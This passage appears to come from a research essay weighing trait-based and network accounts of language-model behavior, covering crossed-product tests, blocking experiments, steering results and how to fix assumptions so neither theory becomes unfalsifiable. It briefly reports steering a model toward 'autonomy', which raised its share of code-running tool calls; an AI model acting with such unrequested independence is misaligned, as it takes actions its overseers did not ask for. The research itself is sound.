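Suppose a direct connection adds 0.30 to the effect of jokes on small talk in the single-trait table, raising it from 0.40 to 0.70. Four of the six comparisons of crossed products still match. The two that fail both involve the effect of jokes on small talk, so the test also shows where the connection is. But if many pairs have connections, too few products may match to reveal the shared trait.

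The other tests should then identify the same pair. Jokes should still make small talk more likely when the experimenter blocks the character or tells the model that a program inserted the jokes. Suppressing jokes should reduce small talk more than the shared trait predicts. Agreement between the tests would be much more convincing than any one of them, because each has different weaknesses.

Some steering results look mixed. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, directions for different traits all made the model act more independently, but in different ways. Steering toward autonomy raised the share of tool calls that ran code from zero to 48 percent, and steering toward tool use raised the share that were web searches to 88 percent. These differences could come from direct connections or from narrower traits below the shared one.

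### Versions that no result could refute

Either account can become flexible enough to survive all four tests. If the number of possible characters is unlimited, there can be one for every possible conversation, and the inference formula can reproduce any pattern of replies. For example, a chatbot that jokes only about food would be playing a character who jokes only about food. An experimenter could always attribute a failed blocking experiment to a part of the character that they didn't find.

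Network theorists have the same freedom if they may change connection weights for every situation or may add components after seeing the results. They could explain the weaker effect of a forced reply by giving forced replies weaker connections. They could even add a component called "being a harsh critic" and connect it to every blunt behavior, making the inferred character a node in the network.

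To avoid this, both sides would have to fix their assumptions in advance. The trait theorist would state how many traits there are, and the network theorist would state which behaviors are components and how many connections are allowed. With eight behaviors, they could each fit their model to 40 of the 56 effects and predict the other 16. Neither could expect perfect predictions, because the measurements are noisy. When Ong and colleagues measured steering effects separately with each half of their prompts, the two sets of results had a rank correlation of 0.73 to 0.86.
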